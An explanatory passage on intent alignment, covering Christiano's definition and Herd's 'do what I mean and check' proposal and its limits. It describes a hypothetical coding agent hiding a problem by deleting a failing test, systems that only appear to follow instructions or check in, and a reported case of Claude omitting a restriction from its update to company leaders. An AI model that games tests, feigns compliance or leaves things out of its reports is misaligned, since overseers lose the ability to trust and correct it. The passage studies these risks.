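In 2018, Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a narrower definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is *trying* to do what that person wants. In Christiano's example, an assistant who buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned, because the assistant meant to buy what the person wanted. This definition, often called *intent alignment*, separates what a system is trying to do from whether it succeeds.

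On this definition, better understanding makes an aligned system safer, because it will buy oranges next time. If a system is trying to do something else, the same understanding can make it more dangerous, because it can predict what its users expect to see and produce it. For example, a coding agent that predicts a user will look for passing tests can hide a problem by deleting a failing test. Without that prediction, it would be worse at hiding the problem.

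Seth Herd, another alignment researcher, has proposed that developers aim for systems that "do what I mean and check". Such a system would try to carry out its instructions as the person meant them, rather than work out what is good for humanity, and would check its understanding before doing anything with serious consequences. People could then correct a misunderstanding before it caused harm, so nobody would have to specify human values in full in advance. Teitelman's DWIM package did something similar when it asked for approval before changing a user's program.

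The proposal gives the system a narrower goal, but developers still have to get the system to pursue it. A system that only appears to follow instructions might also only appear to check with the person. An action can have thousands of effects, and a person who received a full list would probably stop reading. To check well, the system therefore has to predict which effects the person would object to and mention those. A capable language model can probably do this fairly well, but by Keeper's account, Claude left the restriction on skin tone out of its update to the company's leaders.

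Even a perfect check only confirms what the person giving the instructions wants. If that person wants to cheat a customer, the system will still help after confirming the request.
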